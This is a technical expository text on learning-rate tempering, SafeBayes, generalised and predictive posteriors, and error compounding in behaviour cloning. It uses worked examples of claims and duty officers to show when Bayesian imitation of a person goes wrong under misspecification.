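Many common classes of models meet the central condition at some positive η without being convex. A generalised linear model adds up the inputs with adjustable weights and converts the total into a prediction with a fixed formula. One example is logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no choices. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019), de Heide and colleagues give three assumptions under which generalised linear models meet the condition. The paper's convergence bounds for the tempered posterior then shrink as fast as they would if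 the model were right. De Heide and colleagues suspect that one of the assumptions is often unnecessary.

The assumption about extreme outcomes is necessary. Suppose an insurer's payments have no upper limit, and the chance of one above £x falls like 1/x³. If the models use bell curves with different centres but the same spread, the ratio of their probabilities, raised to the power η, grows exponentially with the payment, so its average is infinite for every positive η. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) notes that the regression experiment meets all three assumptions, and that a learning rate below the limit works very well there although ordinary Bayes fails.

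### How SafeBayes picks a rate

Nobody can compute the largest safe rate for a real person, because the average in the central condition depends on her true probabilities. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, chooses a rate from the record instead:

1. Make a grid of rates. In their main regression experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which is 25 values.
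2. For each rate, start from the prior and go through the record in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Take every model's log loss on the new observation, average these losses using the tempered weights, and add the result to a running total for that rate.
4. Choose the rate with the smallest total. If there is a tie, take the largest of the tied rates.

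Step 3 averages the models' losses, whereas ordinary Bayes averages their probabilities and then takes the loss of that average. The SafeBayes score is the expected loss of drawing one model from the tempered posterior and predicting with it alone. No single model has a lower expected loss than the KL-closest one, so blending bad models can't give a posterior a good score.

The invented example with the garages, where the class contains the 85% model and a huge number of patterns, shows the difference. Over 1,000 claims, two learning rates do roughly as follows:

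| | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the posterior weight goes | Patterns | 85% model |
| Mixture's own log loss (nats) | 350 | 420 |
| SafeBayes score (nats) | 1,130 | 430 |
| Wrong guesses on new disputed claims | 50% | 30% |

The mixture has a lower log loss at a rate of 1, but SafeBayes selects 0.5, which makes fewer wrong guesses. At 0.5, each disputed claim removes less weight from the patterns that were wrong about it, so the patterns' average no longer fits the record well enough to overtake the 85% model.

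Grünwald and van Ommen divide the SafeBayes score into two parts. The first rises as η falls, and is at most the best model's loss plus the allowance ln(1/w)/η. The second is a version of the mixability gap, which is large when the models that have weight disagree. In the regression experiment, the gap rose sharply at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes chose a rate close to 0.4 on most runs.

With that rate, the predictions were about as accurate as the data allowed. Half the points were easy and carried little information, so we would expect even a good method to need about twice as many points to reach a given squared error as without them, and SafeBayes needed about twice as many. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected SafeBayes. When the model was right, it was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

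In one set of experiments, SafeBayes did better than ordinary Bayes even with a correct model. Every candidate model used all 50 inputs, and under the prior their effects were likely to be much larger than they really were. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true effects from the prior instead, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method. SafeBayes then usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and lost little accuracy by doing so.

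Whether tuning η helps depends mostly on the score used to choose it. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by the mixture's own log loss, they got values near 1 and no improvement. Cross-validation, which scores each η on points left out of the fit, worked well with squared error and terribly with log loss. They also tried four versions of SafeBayes. One requires the user to set a noise variance in advance, and it sometimes did worse than ordinary Bayes. None of the other three was clearly best.

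Grünwald's 2012 theorem gives SafeBayes a guarantee for independent draws if the ratio between any two models' probabilities is bounded and the prior puts enough weight near the KL-closest model. The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed so far, not to the latest one, though Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that this restriction comes only from the method of proof. Their regression models violate the bound on the ratios, so the theorem does not cover SafeBayes's good results there, which are experimental.

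### Rates that correct the width of the posterior

Other methods choose η to make credible intervals the right width. In the notation of the sandwich formula, tempering changes the variance of a one-parameter posterior from 1/(nH) to 1/(ηnH). Setting η = H/V makes this equal to V/(nH²), the variance of the estimate between records.

For the officer who decides whole batches of ten claims at once, H is 40 and V is 400, so the right learning rate η is 0.1. With that rate, the posterior after 100 batches has the correct standard deviation of 0.05, instead of the 0.016 that ordinary updating gives. If she alternated strictly between "pay" and "query", the ordinary interval would be too wide, so η would have to be above 1.

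As Jewson points out, a single rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter. Suppose the same model has a second parameter for motor claims, which the officer does decide one at a time. The ordinary posterior has the right width for that parameter, so η = 0.1 would make it about three times too wide.

In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), Wu and Martin review four selection methods, including SafeBayes. Holmes and Walker's method measures how far a record moves the posterior from the prior. The measure they recommend is proportional to η², so they arrive at

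η = √( average movement if the closest model were right / average movement on real records ).

If real records move the posterior four times as much as the closest model implies, this gives η = 0.5. Lyddon and colleagues give an explicit formula for η, which they calibrate by randomly reweighting the data. Syring and Martin look for the η at which intervals contain the best parameter value with their stated probability. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes their method as computationally demanding, because it refits the model to many resampled data sets for each candidate η.

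These methods can disagree because only some of them aim for intervals of the right width.

### When the learning rate hardly affects predictions

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) find that the learning rate affects predictions in small samples but has almost no effect in moderate or large ones, which seems to contradict the regression experiment. In one simulation they drew data from a bell curve and tried rates from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 data sets. Over a wide range of rates, the predictions were almost equally close to the true distribution. The same happened in a regression with a misspecified model.

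The family "pays with probability q" behaves the same way. With a uniform prior, the tempered version of Laplace's rule gives "pay" a probability of (ηk + 1)/(ηn + 2) after k payments in n claims. After 19 payments in 20 claims, the probability is 0.91 with η = 1 and 0.73 with η = 0.1. After 9,500 payments in 10,000 claims, it is 0.9499 with η = 1 and 0.9491 with η = 0.1.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that all rates between two fixed positive limits lead to nearly the same predictions as the best-fitting single model. They assume that models with similar parameters make similar predictions, and that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest model at every rate under consideration. The result also covers a rate η that shrinks as the record grows, provided ηn still grows without limit.

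The assumption that the posterior concentrates explains the apparent conflict. In the regression experiment, the posterior was still spread over wrong curves for about the first 100 points. With the endless bad rules, the ordinary posterior never concentrates near the good one. A smaller rate can improve predictions in those cases, but it helps little once the ordinary posterior has concentrated near the closest model. The size of a moderate sample therefore depends on the model class. A few hundred claims are plenty for a model with one adjustable probability, but may be too few for a model with 100 inputs.

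A posterior that has settled can still give badly calibrated predictions, because the closest model may be badly calibrated. McLatchie and colleagues stress that tempering doesn't fix this. In *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) prove a matching result for parameter estimates in low-dimensional models. For any fixed positive η, the tempered posterior's mean behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples. For the officer with the £10,000 rule, that mean is still close to 0.95 whichever fixed η is used, even for large claims.

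In practice people choose η from the data, so it can change as the record grows. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared five ways of choosing η in a small regression, using samples of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 points. The outcome depended on three inputs, but in the misspecified case the model left out the most important one.

The rates chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant, as did those chosen by cross-validation with squared error. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the mixture's log loss on left-out points, chose rates that fell roughly as 1/n when the model was misspecified. This was probably because the missing input doubled the real noise while the model's assumed noise stayed fixed. The mixture can widen its predictions to match the real noise only if the posterior over the coefficients stays wide, which requires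 ηn to stop growing.

When the model was right, Bayesian cross-validation often chose an effectively infinite rate, which amounts to using only the best-fitting model. Choosing the rate by squared error on a held-out test set did this about half the time in large samples, whether or not the model was right.

Ray and colleagues prove that if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior still narrows to a bell curve around the best-fitting value. But its average parameter value is as accurate as the maximum likelihood estimate only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01.

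Ray and colleagues also tried the methods on wage data for 28,155 American men, taking subsamples of up to 5,000. Even after they removed useful inputs from the model, SafeBayes nearly always chose a rate close to 1. The wage data therefore show little sign of the failure that SafeBayes was designed to repair, while the large gains in the regression experiment come from data constructed to cause that failure. But the wage study is a limited test, because its models had few inputs and it used the version of SafeBayes with a fixed noise variance, which had performed worst in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

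### Mistakes that remain at every rate

Tempering multiplies all the evidence by the same number, so it can't change which of two models the evidence favours. In the duty officer's case, model A, which ignores nearly all alarms, leads model B by 181 nats on average after 100,000 calls. With η = 0.5 its lead is about 90 nats, which still means odds of around 10^39 to 1.

A much smaller rate would only delay the outcome. With η = 0.01, A's lead after 100,000 calls is 1.8 nats, so B keeps about 14% of the weight. After a million calls, the lead is 18 nats and B has almost no weight. SafeBayes wouldn't choose such a low rate on a long record, because A has the lower average log loss and moving weight to it sooner improves the score.

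The fair coin with the 1/3 and 2/3 models causes a different problem for SafeBayes. Each model has an average loss of

½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1.5 = 0.752 nats per flip.

Both models have an expected loss of 0.752 nats per flip, so any weighted average of their losses is also 0.752, and the expected SafeBayes score is the same at every learning rate. A fixed equal average of the two models' probabilities has an expected loss of only 0.693 nats per flip, but the score doesn't reflect this improvement because it averages the models' losses, not their predictions.

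On an actual record, which rate gets the lowest score depends on chance. At η = 1, nearly all the weight is usually on one model, and chance moves the total score over 10,000 flips by about 35 nats either way. But the rate greatly affects the predictions. At η = 2^(−8), the lowest rate in the grid, the log odds between the models after 10,000 flips are typically about 0.27, so the mixture gives heads a probability within about 0.02 of the correct 0.5. At η = 1, it usually gives a probability near 1/3 or 2/3.

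Choosing the learning rate by the mixture's own log loss would give the low rate here, although the same method failed in the regression experiment. Blending improves the probabilities in both cases, but in the regression it also made the central prediction worse. The right score for choosing the rate therefore depends on whether the imitator acts on the probabilities or on the central prediction.

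### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson's *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) assumes that the real record is a slightly distorted version of one that a model could have produced. Its coarsened posterior therefore updates each model's weight by the probability that the model would produce a record close to the real one, whereas ordinary Bayes uses the probability of the exact record. The coarsened posterior is mathematically the same kind of posterior as in approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data from each model and keeps the models whose simulations resemble the real data.

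One can approximate a coarsened posterior by tempering with a rate that falls as the record grows, for example

η = 100 / (100 + n).

The evidence then counts for as much as ηn choices, which is always fewer than 100. Because the posterior never concentrates, McLatchie and colleagues' result doesn't apply, and the method can keep affecting predictions however long the record is.

For the fair coin, coarsening works well. After 10,000 flips, the log odds are typically about 69 nats under ordinary Bayes, and this rate reduces them to about 0.7, or odds of 2 to 1. The mixture's probability of heads is then typically within about 0.06 of the correct 0.5. As the record grows, the weights return to the equal prior weights, which happen to be right.

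The number 100 is a setting that the user has to choose. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the correct blend puts 80% of its weight on the 2/3 model. That model gains 0.139 nats per flip, so with a setting of 100 its log odds approach 13.9, and the mixture again predicts almost exactly as the 2/3 model does. A setting of 10 would give long-run log odds of 1.39, which corresponds to the correct weight of 80%. But we would need to know the coin's true share of heads to choose 10.

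For the duty officer, the setting of 100 keeps A's average lead below 0.2 nats, so B keeps about 45% of the weight. The mixture then gives escalation a probability of about 0.44 on an alarm, which is far better than A's 0.011 but well below the officer's 0.95. B keeps this much weight mainly because it started with half the prior weight. If it had started with 1%, it would have stayed near 1%.

The same setting prevents the predictor from learning rare patterns. Model A with the added exception "but escalate 95% of alarms" overtakes plain A after about four alarms under ordinary Bayes, and after about seven with a fixed η of 0.5. But the exception gains only about 0.004 nats per call on average, so with the coarsened rate its total gain stays near or below 0.4 nats, even after millions of calls. For the model with the exception to overtake plain A in the long run, the 100 in the coarsened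 rate would have to be raised above about 3,400.

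## Changing what is fitted: loss functions, averaging weights and wider classes

In the duty officer's case, giving some choices more weight than others can overturn model A's lead, which a lower learning rate can't do. Over 100,000 calls, A gained about 590 nats relative to model B on routine calls and lost about 409 on alarms. If each alarm counts c times, B wins once c is above 590/409, or about 1.44.

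### From log loss to other losses

Counting alarms more heavily amounts to replacing log loss with a different loss. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, propose a version of Bayes' rule that works with almost any loss:

new weight of model i ∝ wᵢ × e^(−k × total loss of model i on the record),

where k is a positive scale factor. With log loss and k = 1, the exponential is the probability that model i gave to the record, so this is ordinary Bayes. For the duty officer, the loss on a call is the log loss, multiplied by c if the call is an alarm. The models needn't even give probabilities. Someone who only wants to know a typical payment could use the distance between a proposed amount and each actual payment as the loss. Statisticians call the resulting weights a Gibbs posterior.

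The exponential form comes from requiring coherence, which means that the weights should be the same whether the data arrive all at once or in pieces. Bissiri and colleagues start from the same trade-off that justifies ordinary Bayes, between average loss and a penalty for moving away from the prior. They prove that coherence requires the penalty to be the KL divergence, which gives the formula above.

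The scale k needs calibrating. As Jewson explains, multiplying a loss by a constant changes how concentrated the posterior is, though not which model has the lowest loss. Log loss has a natural scale because probabilities must add up to 1, but most other losses don't have one. Squared error in pence is 10,000 times squared error in pounds, so switching from pounds to pence could by itself turn a cautious update into near certainty.

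One method Bissiri and colleagues suggest treats the prior as worth a single observation. It sets k so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss on one observation, multiplied by k, equals the expected penalty from the prior. For squared error, a bell-curve prior and payments with a standard deviation of £100, this gives k = 1/(2 × 100²), the same scale as in ordinary Bayes with bell-curve errors.

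Bissiri and colleagues regard the new weights as valid beliefs about which model has the lowest expected loss. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, proving that the weights are ordinary Bayesian beliefs only if the loss is a log loss, apart from its scale and any term that is the same for every model. To pass this test, e^(−k × loss) summed over all possible choices must give the same total for every model. When alarms count 1.5 times and k is 1, the total on an alarm is 0.985 for model A and 0.937 for model B, so this loss fails the test.

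In that case, McAlinn and Takanashi argue, the weights are a rule for choosing at random among models. A weight of 90% on B doesn't mean B has a 90% chance of being right. The weights also can't show whether one class of models is better than another. Ordinary Bayes compares classes by the probability each mixture gives the record. Adding the same amount to every model's loss changes the corresponding total here but leaves the weights unchanged.

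### Setting weights by the stakes

The record shows what the duty officer did, but not how much harm a mistake would have done, so someone has to decide which calls are alarms and how much each one counts. Weighting alarms by the ratio of harms can favour the more harmful model, because log loss measures errors in probabilities, not harm. Suppose a missed alarm does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary escalation. A weight of 10 then puts B about 3,500 nats ahead. But if the imitator chooses at random using the predicted probabilities, B does less harm only when the ratio is above 15, so the weighting errs towards escalation here.

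Large weights also make a few observations count as many. If alarms have their own escalation rate with a uniform prior, ordinary Bayes gives escalation a probability of 2/3 after one escalated alarm. With a weight of 15, the probability is 16/17, or 94%, as if the officer had escalated fifteen alarms. Dividing all the weights by 15 avoids this without changing which model fits the weighted data best. Each alarm then counts once and each routine call counts one fifteenth, which matters little because there are so many routine calls.

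Weighting only changes which of the available models fits best. If every model in the class had a single escalation rate for all calls, a weight of 15 on alarms would raise the best rate from 1.1% to 2.4%. The imitator would still miss nearly every alarm, and it would escalate more than twice as many routine calls as the officer does.

### Judging a model by what it earns

Fitting can also take account of the stakes through the actions that each model recommends. In *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, Massari and Newton describe a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a bettor who wins a dollar for each correct guess. The bettor has two models, which give heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9. Their KL divergences from the true distribution are 0.127 and 0.154 nats, so Bayesian updating converges on the 0.45 model. The bettor then bets on tails and wins an average of 30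 cents a flip. With the 0.9 model, the bettor would bet on heads and win an average of 70 cents.

Massari and Newton replace the probability that a model gave to each outcome with

e^( α × payoff + (1 − α) × ln(probability) ),

where the payoff is what one earns by acting on the model and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much payoff matters. They prove that, if the log probabilities are bounded, the weight concentrates on models that come arbitrarily close to the highest expected value of the exponent. In the coin example, the 0.9 model wins once α is above about 0.06.

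This method can also favour model B. Suppose an imitator takes the more probable action and scores one point whenever it matches the officer. Both models match her on 99% of routine calls, but A matches her on 5% of alarms and B on 95%. B therefore scores 0.0009 more points per call, while A's log loss is 0.0018 nats lower, so the method favours B if α is above about two thirds. If a match on an alarm scores 15 points, that threshold falls to about 0.12.

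Updating every model requires knowing what each model's recommended action would have earned, even if nobody took that action. Massari and Newton imagine a population in which some people follow each model and everyone sees the same events. An imitator can work out from the record how often each model would have matched the person, but usually not how much harm a mismatch would have done.

A model chosen for its payoffs may also fail when the payoffs change. The 0.9 model works well for even bets on this coin. But if a ticket that pays a dollar on heads costs 80 cents, the model predicts an average profit of 10 cents, while the bettor loses 10 cents on average. At α = 1, the learner would be indifferent between this model and one with the correct probability of 0.7, because both lead to a bet on heads in the original bet.

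### Losses that discount surprises

Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue for giving less weight to surprising observations. People find the probabilities of rare events especially hard to judge, yet log loss penalises errors in them without limit, while losses in real decisions are usually limited. In the paper's example of a medical treatment policy, treating most people correctly would probably matter more than a few extreme cases.

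The β-divergence, also called the density power divergence, limits the effect of a surprise. When a model gives probability m(x) to the observed choice x, its loss is

−(1/β) × m(x)^β + (1/(1 + β)) × sum over all choices y of m(y)^(1+β).

As β approaches zero, the difference in loss between any two models approaches their difference in log loss. For any positive β, the loss on a single choice is finite even if m(x) is zero.

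As an example of the drawback, suppose a claims officer refers one claim in 1,000 to a fraud team, for reasons not in the record. One model correctly predicts this rate, and another predicts one referral in a million. Under log loss, the correct model leads the other by about 59 nats after 10,000 claims. With β = 0.5 and a scale of 1, it leads by only 0.41 nats. If the two models started with equal weight, the correct one therefore has only 60% of the weight after those 10,000 claims, which include about ten referrals.

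Raising the scale doesn't remove this imbalance. For the officer who pays 95% of claims, changing from log loss to β = 0.5 reduces the steady model's average gain over the coin-toss model by only about a third, from 0.478 to 0.301, but it reduces the gain from getting fraud referrals right by a factor of 145. The method protects a model from a few strange entries in the record, but those entries may be the person's most important choices.

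The β-divergence doesn't always harm predictions for rare situations in this way. With β = 0.5, the duty officer's model B beats A by about 69 over 100,000 calls. A's advantage came from predicting the small share of routine calls that she escalates, and the β-divergence discounts that advantage more than A's large error on alarms. This result depends on the models distinguishing alarms from routine calls, so that escalating an alarm isn't a surprise under model B. The fraud referrals are a surprise under both models because neither distinguishes suspicious claims from the rest.

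Jewson and colleagues also consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the distance is ε and payoffs range from 0 to 1, acting on the model lowers the expected payoff by at most 2ε compared with acting on the true probabilities. For the model that nearly rules out fraud, ε is about 0.001, so the loss is at most about 0.2% of the range of payoffs. But if a missed fraud could cost £1 million, that is still up to about £2,000 per claim.

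### Choosing averaging weights directly

Stacking, which Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman developed for Bayesian models in 2018, chooses the averaging weights by how well the average predicts. It looks for weights a₁, a₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

sum over choices x of ln( a₁m₁(x) + a₂m₂(x) + … ).

Stacking fits each model's parameters to every choice in the record except x, then scores the model's prediction of x, so that no model scores well just because it was fitted to x.

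For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, stacking the 1/3 and 2/3 models gives weights close to the correct 20% and 80%. The weight on the 2/3 model has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after 100 flips and 1.5 after 10,000.

Stacking helps less with the duty officer. In a long record, it gives B about 22% of the weight, so the weighted average gives escalation a probability of only about 0.22 on an alarm. The average KL divergence falls from 0.0041 to 0.0019 nats per call, but an imitator that always takes the more probable action would still never escalate. Separate weights for alarms and routine calls would fix this.

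With many models, stacking can fit noise. In the earlier garage example, one pattern happens to match every past decision. The patterns have no adjustable numbers, so leaving a choice out doesn't change their predictions. Stacking therefore gives the matching pattern all the weight, although that pattern does no better than chance on new disputed claims. Stacking also uses past choices as a stand-in for future ones, so a record with no alarms gives no information about which model handles alarms well.

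### Posteriors built for prediction

Stacking has no prior to hold the weights back. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, add one. With log loss, their posterior is the set of weights Q that minimises

λ × (average log loss of the Q-weighted mixture on the record) + KL divergence of Q from the prior.

Ordinary Bayes uses almost the same formula, but it averages the models' own log losses instead of taking the log loss of their mixture. λ sets how strongly the data count, and the main theorems let it grow roughly as √n. In the coin example, with equal prior weights and λ = √n, the 2/3 model has about 77% of the weight after 10,000 flips, slightly below the correct 80% because of the prior.

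McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with independent data and some technical conditions, the predictions approach those of the best average of models. If some average beats every single model, the new posterior eventually predicts better than a Gibbs posterior based on the same score. If a single model is exactly right, the two posteriors differ little in large samples. The prediction intervals have the correct coverage in the long run if some average is exactly right, but not in general.

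This posterior can keep uncertainty that ordinary Bayes loses. In data on 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the ordinary posterior for the effect of distance on success narrowed to almost a single value. The new posterior had two peaks, which may reflect two groups of golfers with different skills. A record of an officer with two habits could also produce two peaks, which would be a sign that no single model fits but wouldn't identify the missing cause.

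The new posterior also improved predictions. McLatchie and colleagues used a regression model with 21 parameters to estimate redshift, a measure of how far light has stretched towards the red, for about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident above the 90% level, while the new posterior's coverage was far better. The new posterior had a lower log loss on house prices in 506 areas of Boston, even though neighbouring prices depend on each other and the theorems assume independence.

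The main difficulty is computation. The posterior has no explicit formula, so McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of parameter values that move together and influence one another. They concede that this is slow, needs careful tuning and isn't feasible in high dimensions without better algorithms. We also can't simply update the old weights after a new choice, because the best weight for each model depends on all the others. An earlier method by Lai and Yao (2024) restricts the posterior to a convenient family of distributions, which McLatchie and colleagues say leaves an error that more data can't remove. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) instead derives an approximation that a computer can evaluate directly at any parameter value, with an error that shrinks rapidly.

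Averaging models can't add something they all lack. No average of the steady, coin-toss and repeat models of the claims officer can capture her tendency to query large claims.

### Adding models along the way

If no average of the models works, someone can propose a new model after seeing part of the record. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no way to add it. *Bayesian learning* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) studies "open-minded" versions of Bayes' rule, which the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed. In the simplest version, a new model receives some share of the current weight, and the other models' weights shrink in proportion.

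If the true model is in the class and people eventually stop adding models, the predictions still converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that convergence is no longer guaranteed if people never stop adding them. Suppose an officer pays 90% of claims at random and the class already contains the correct model. Every so often, somebody adds a model that assigns probability 1 to her querying the next claim, and gives it 10% of the weight. The predicted probability of "pay" then drops to about 0.81 each time. Each false model loses all its weight at the next payment, but somebody later adds another.

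Weighting each new model by how well it explains the old data can fail, because whoever proposes the model has already seen those data. After 100 claims, the correct model has typically given the record a probability of about e^(−32.5), while a model written to match the record exactly gives it a probability of 1. A prior weight of one in 100 trillion is then enough to put the new model roughly level with the correct one. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that another version, which limits the total prior weight available to all future models, can also fail.

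Their solution gives a new model no credit for the past. It treats the model as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the mixture did, and also limits the total prior weight of newcomers. The convergence guarantee then holds again. A loss bound also survives without any true model. If a newcomer has prior weight w and M is the mixture's probability for the record, then

M(whole record) ≥ w × M(record before it joined) × m(record since).

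From the time a model joins with prior weight w, the mixture loses at most ln(1/w) nats more than that model. One could reserve half the prior weight for newcomers and give the kth one a weight of 1/(2k(k + 1)). The extra loss relative to the thousandth newcomer would then be at most only 14.5 nats.

This slows learning from patterns already in the record. Suppose someone notices that the duty officer escalated four past alarms and adds the exception "but escalate 95% of alarms" to model A. With an allowance of about 14 nats, the edited model overtakes A only after about four new alarms, or roughly 4,000 calls. De Heide and Sterkenburg leave open who should propose new models and when.

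### Models of part of a person's behaviour

It may be easier to describe one habit accurately than to write a complete model of a person. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, lets a hypothesis leave some behaviour open by making it a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "she queries at least 99% of claims of £10,000 or more" contains every distribution with that property, whatever it predicts about smaller claims. An agent using the framework judges an action by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set.

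A betting game illustrates the difference. An opponent has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He picks one, and the bettor may answer it or decline. If she answers, she wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. A Bayesian bettor who assumes that his pick is independent of whether she would be right expects to gain 5 cents. But suppose the opponent knows the correct answers, can predict hers, and picks a question she will get wrong whenever there is one. She would get at least one wrong three times in four, so she loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian bettor who makes no assumption about how he picks declines, because in the worst case she would lose money on average by betting.

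Kosoy has proved guarantees for some problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options. Roughly, the agent's average payoff approaches at least the worst-case value that the true hypothesis allows. These results assume that one of the sets is correct, which is a weaker assumption than that a single complete model is correct. However, they are about the agent's payoffs and don't directly bound an imitator's log loss.

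For log loss, a simpler method gives such a bound. An ordinary mixture can't use a partial model without filling its gaps, and the model loses weight if they are filled badly. If the model of large claims predicts "pay" and "query" with equal probability on small claims, its average loss over all claims is about 0.66 nats, compared with 0.215 for the steady model. Bayes' rule then gives almost no weight to the only model that is right about large claims.

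We can instead let a partial model abstain. On each choice, only the models that cover the situation make a prediction. Bayes' rule then redistributes weight among those models, keeping their combined weight the same. Model i's weight is multiplied by mᵢ(choice)/M(choice) when it predicts, where M is now the average of the predicting models, and doesn't change when it abstains. Since no weight can exceed 1, taking logarithms gives

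mixture's loss on the choices that model i covers ≤ model i's loss on those choices + ln(1/wᵢ).

This bound, unlike the usual loss bound, applies separately to each part of the record that some model covers. Suppose we add a model that gives escalation a probability of 0.95 on alarms and abstains on routine calls, with a prior weight of one in a million. It overtakes model A after about four alarms, and routine calls can't count against it as they did against model B. But the bound gives no protection in a rare situation that nobody thought to describe.

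## Estimating how errors grow when the imitator acts many times

A mixture that only predicts a person starts each prediction from the record of what she did. When an imitator acts in her place, its own choices make up the recent record, and a mistake can lead to situations she never encountered.

The repeat model of the claims officer, which gives a probability of 0.8 to the last decision being repeated, shows how large the difference can be. She pays 95% of claims, so when the model predicts her decisions, it gives "pay" an average probability of 0.77. When it acts alone, it repeats its own last decision 80% of the time, and in the long run it pays only half of all claims.

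A mistake can do more damage when it leads to a situation the record doesn't cover. Suppose the officer works through case files of 1,000 steps and never leaves out a document. While the file is complete, an imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving one out at each step. Once a document is missing, the record contains no evidence about what she would do, and in the worst case the imitator gets every later step wrong. In that case it makes about 368 mistakes per file on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps. With files of 100 steps, the figures are 4.9 and 0.1. While mistakes are rare, the expected number grows with the square of the file's length.

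### Long sequences when the person is in the class

Behaviour cloning means fitting a model to recorded choices and then acting on it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the cloned model's errors need not compound if the model class contains the person's true behaviour and the fitting uses log loss.

The proof treats a whole sequence of actions as one unit. Until the imitator first departs from what the person would do, both face the same situations, so the chance of at least one departure is the same whether the person acts and the imitator predicts, or the imitator acts and the person comments. If the payoff from a whole sequence lies between 0 and R, the imitator's expected payoff is lower than the person's by at most R times that chance.

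Selecting the model with the lowest log loss keeps the chance that it departs from the officer somewhere in a file small. Suppose the class has 1,000 models, the record has 10,000 files, and the officer's choices follow a fixed rule. With 95% confidence, the best-fitting model departs from her in less than 1% of new files, however long the files are. A model that was wrong on one step in 1,000 would depart from her in 63% of files of 1,000 steps. But over the 10 million steps in 10,000 such files, its log loss would be about 10,000 nats higher than the correct model's, so it would not be the best-fitting model.

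The guarantee also requires that the number of models doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. This is plausible if a model applies the same rule at every step. If each step has its own adjustable rule, the number of possible models grows exponentially with the length, and the bound grows in proportion to the length. If each step can earn up to one point, the payoff cap R equals the number of steps, so the possible shortfall in points also grows with the length. When the person's choices are partly random, the bound shrinks more slowly, as one over the square root of the number of records.

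Foster and colleagues tested the result by training imitators to copy programs that had learned to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. With payoffs scaled to a fixed range, the imitator's shortfall stayed the same for the robot as runs got longer and fell slightly for the game. In simplified tests on generated text, performance depended little on length, although the pattern was less clear.

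### A model that is wrong once in 20,000 batches

Without realizability, the guarantee can fail. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the failure with the Hellinger distance between the sequences a person produces and those a model produces. With p for her probabilities and m for the model's,

squared Hellinger distance = sum over sequences of ( √p(sequence) − √m(sequence) )².

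The squared Hellinger distance between the person's and the model's probabilities for whole sequences is 0 if the probabilities agree and 2 if the two never produce the same sequence. If each sequence is given a score from 0 to 1, by any rule, the model's expected score is below the person's by at most the square root of this distance. Unlike KL divergence, the squared distance stays small when an otherwise accurate model rules out something the person does once in 20,000 sequences.

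The approximation factor C compares the model that a method selects with the best one available:

selected model's squared distance ≤ C × smallest squared distance in the class + an error that shrinks with more data.

A factor of 1 would mean that, with unlimited data, the method does as well as the best model. For log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues construct a class of two models for which the factor grows with the sequence length H. If the best model's squared distance is ε², the selected model's is of order ε² × H.

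The paper's construction also works for a claims officer who receives claims in batches of 1,000. One batch in 20,000 carries a fraud warning, and she queries every claim in it. She pays every claim in the ordinary batches. The no-warning model predicts her perfectly on ordinary batches, but gives each query in a warning batch a probability of only 0.1. The Monday model predicts her perfectly on warning batches and on ordinary batches that don't arrive on a Monday. A fifth of batches arrive on Mondays. When one of these is ordinary, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to her querying the first claim.

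| | No-warning model | Monday model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batches with a mistake | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Average log loss per batch (nats) | 0.115 | 0.045 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0001 | 0.042 |

Here ε² is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, so ε² × H is 0.1. Log loss selects the Monday model, whose squared distance is 0.042, about 420 times the smallest available, so the guaranteed limit on the lost score rises from 1% to about 20%.

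Log loss selects it because a single warning batch adds 2,303 nats to the no-warning model's loss, 2.3 for each of the 1,000 queries. The Hellinger distance counts that batch as one wrong sequence. If the batches were ten times as long, the log loss would be ten times as large, but the distance would hardly change.

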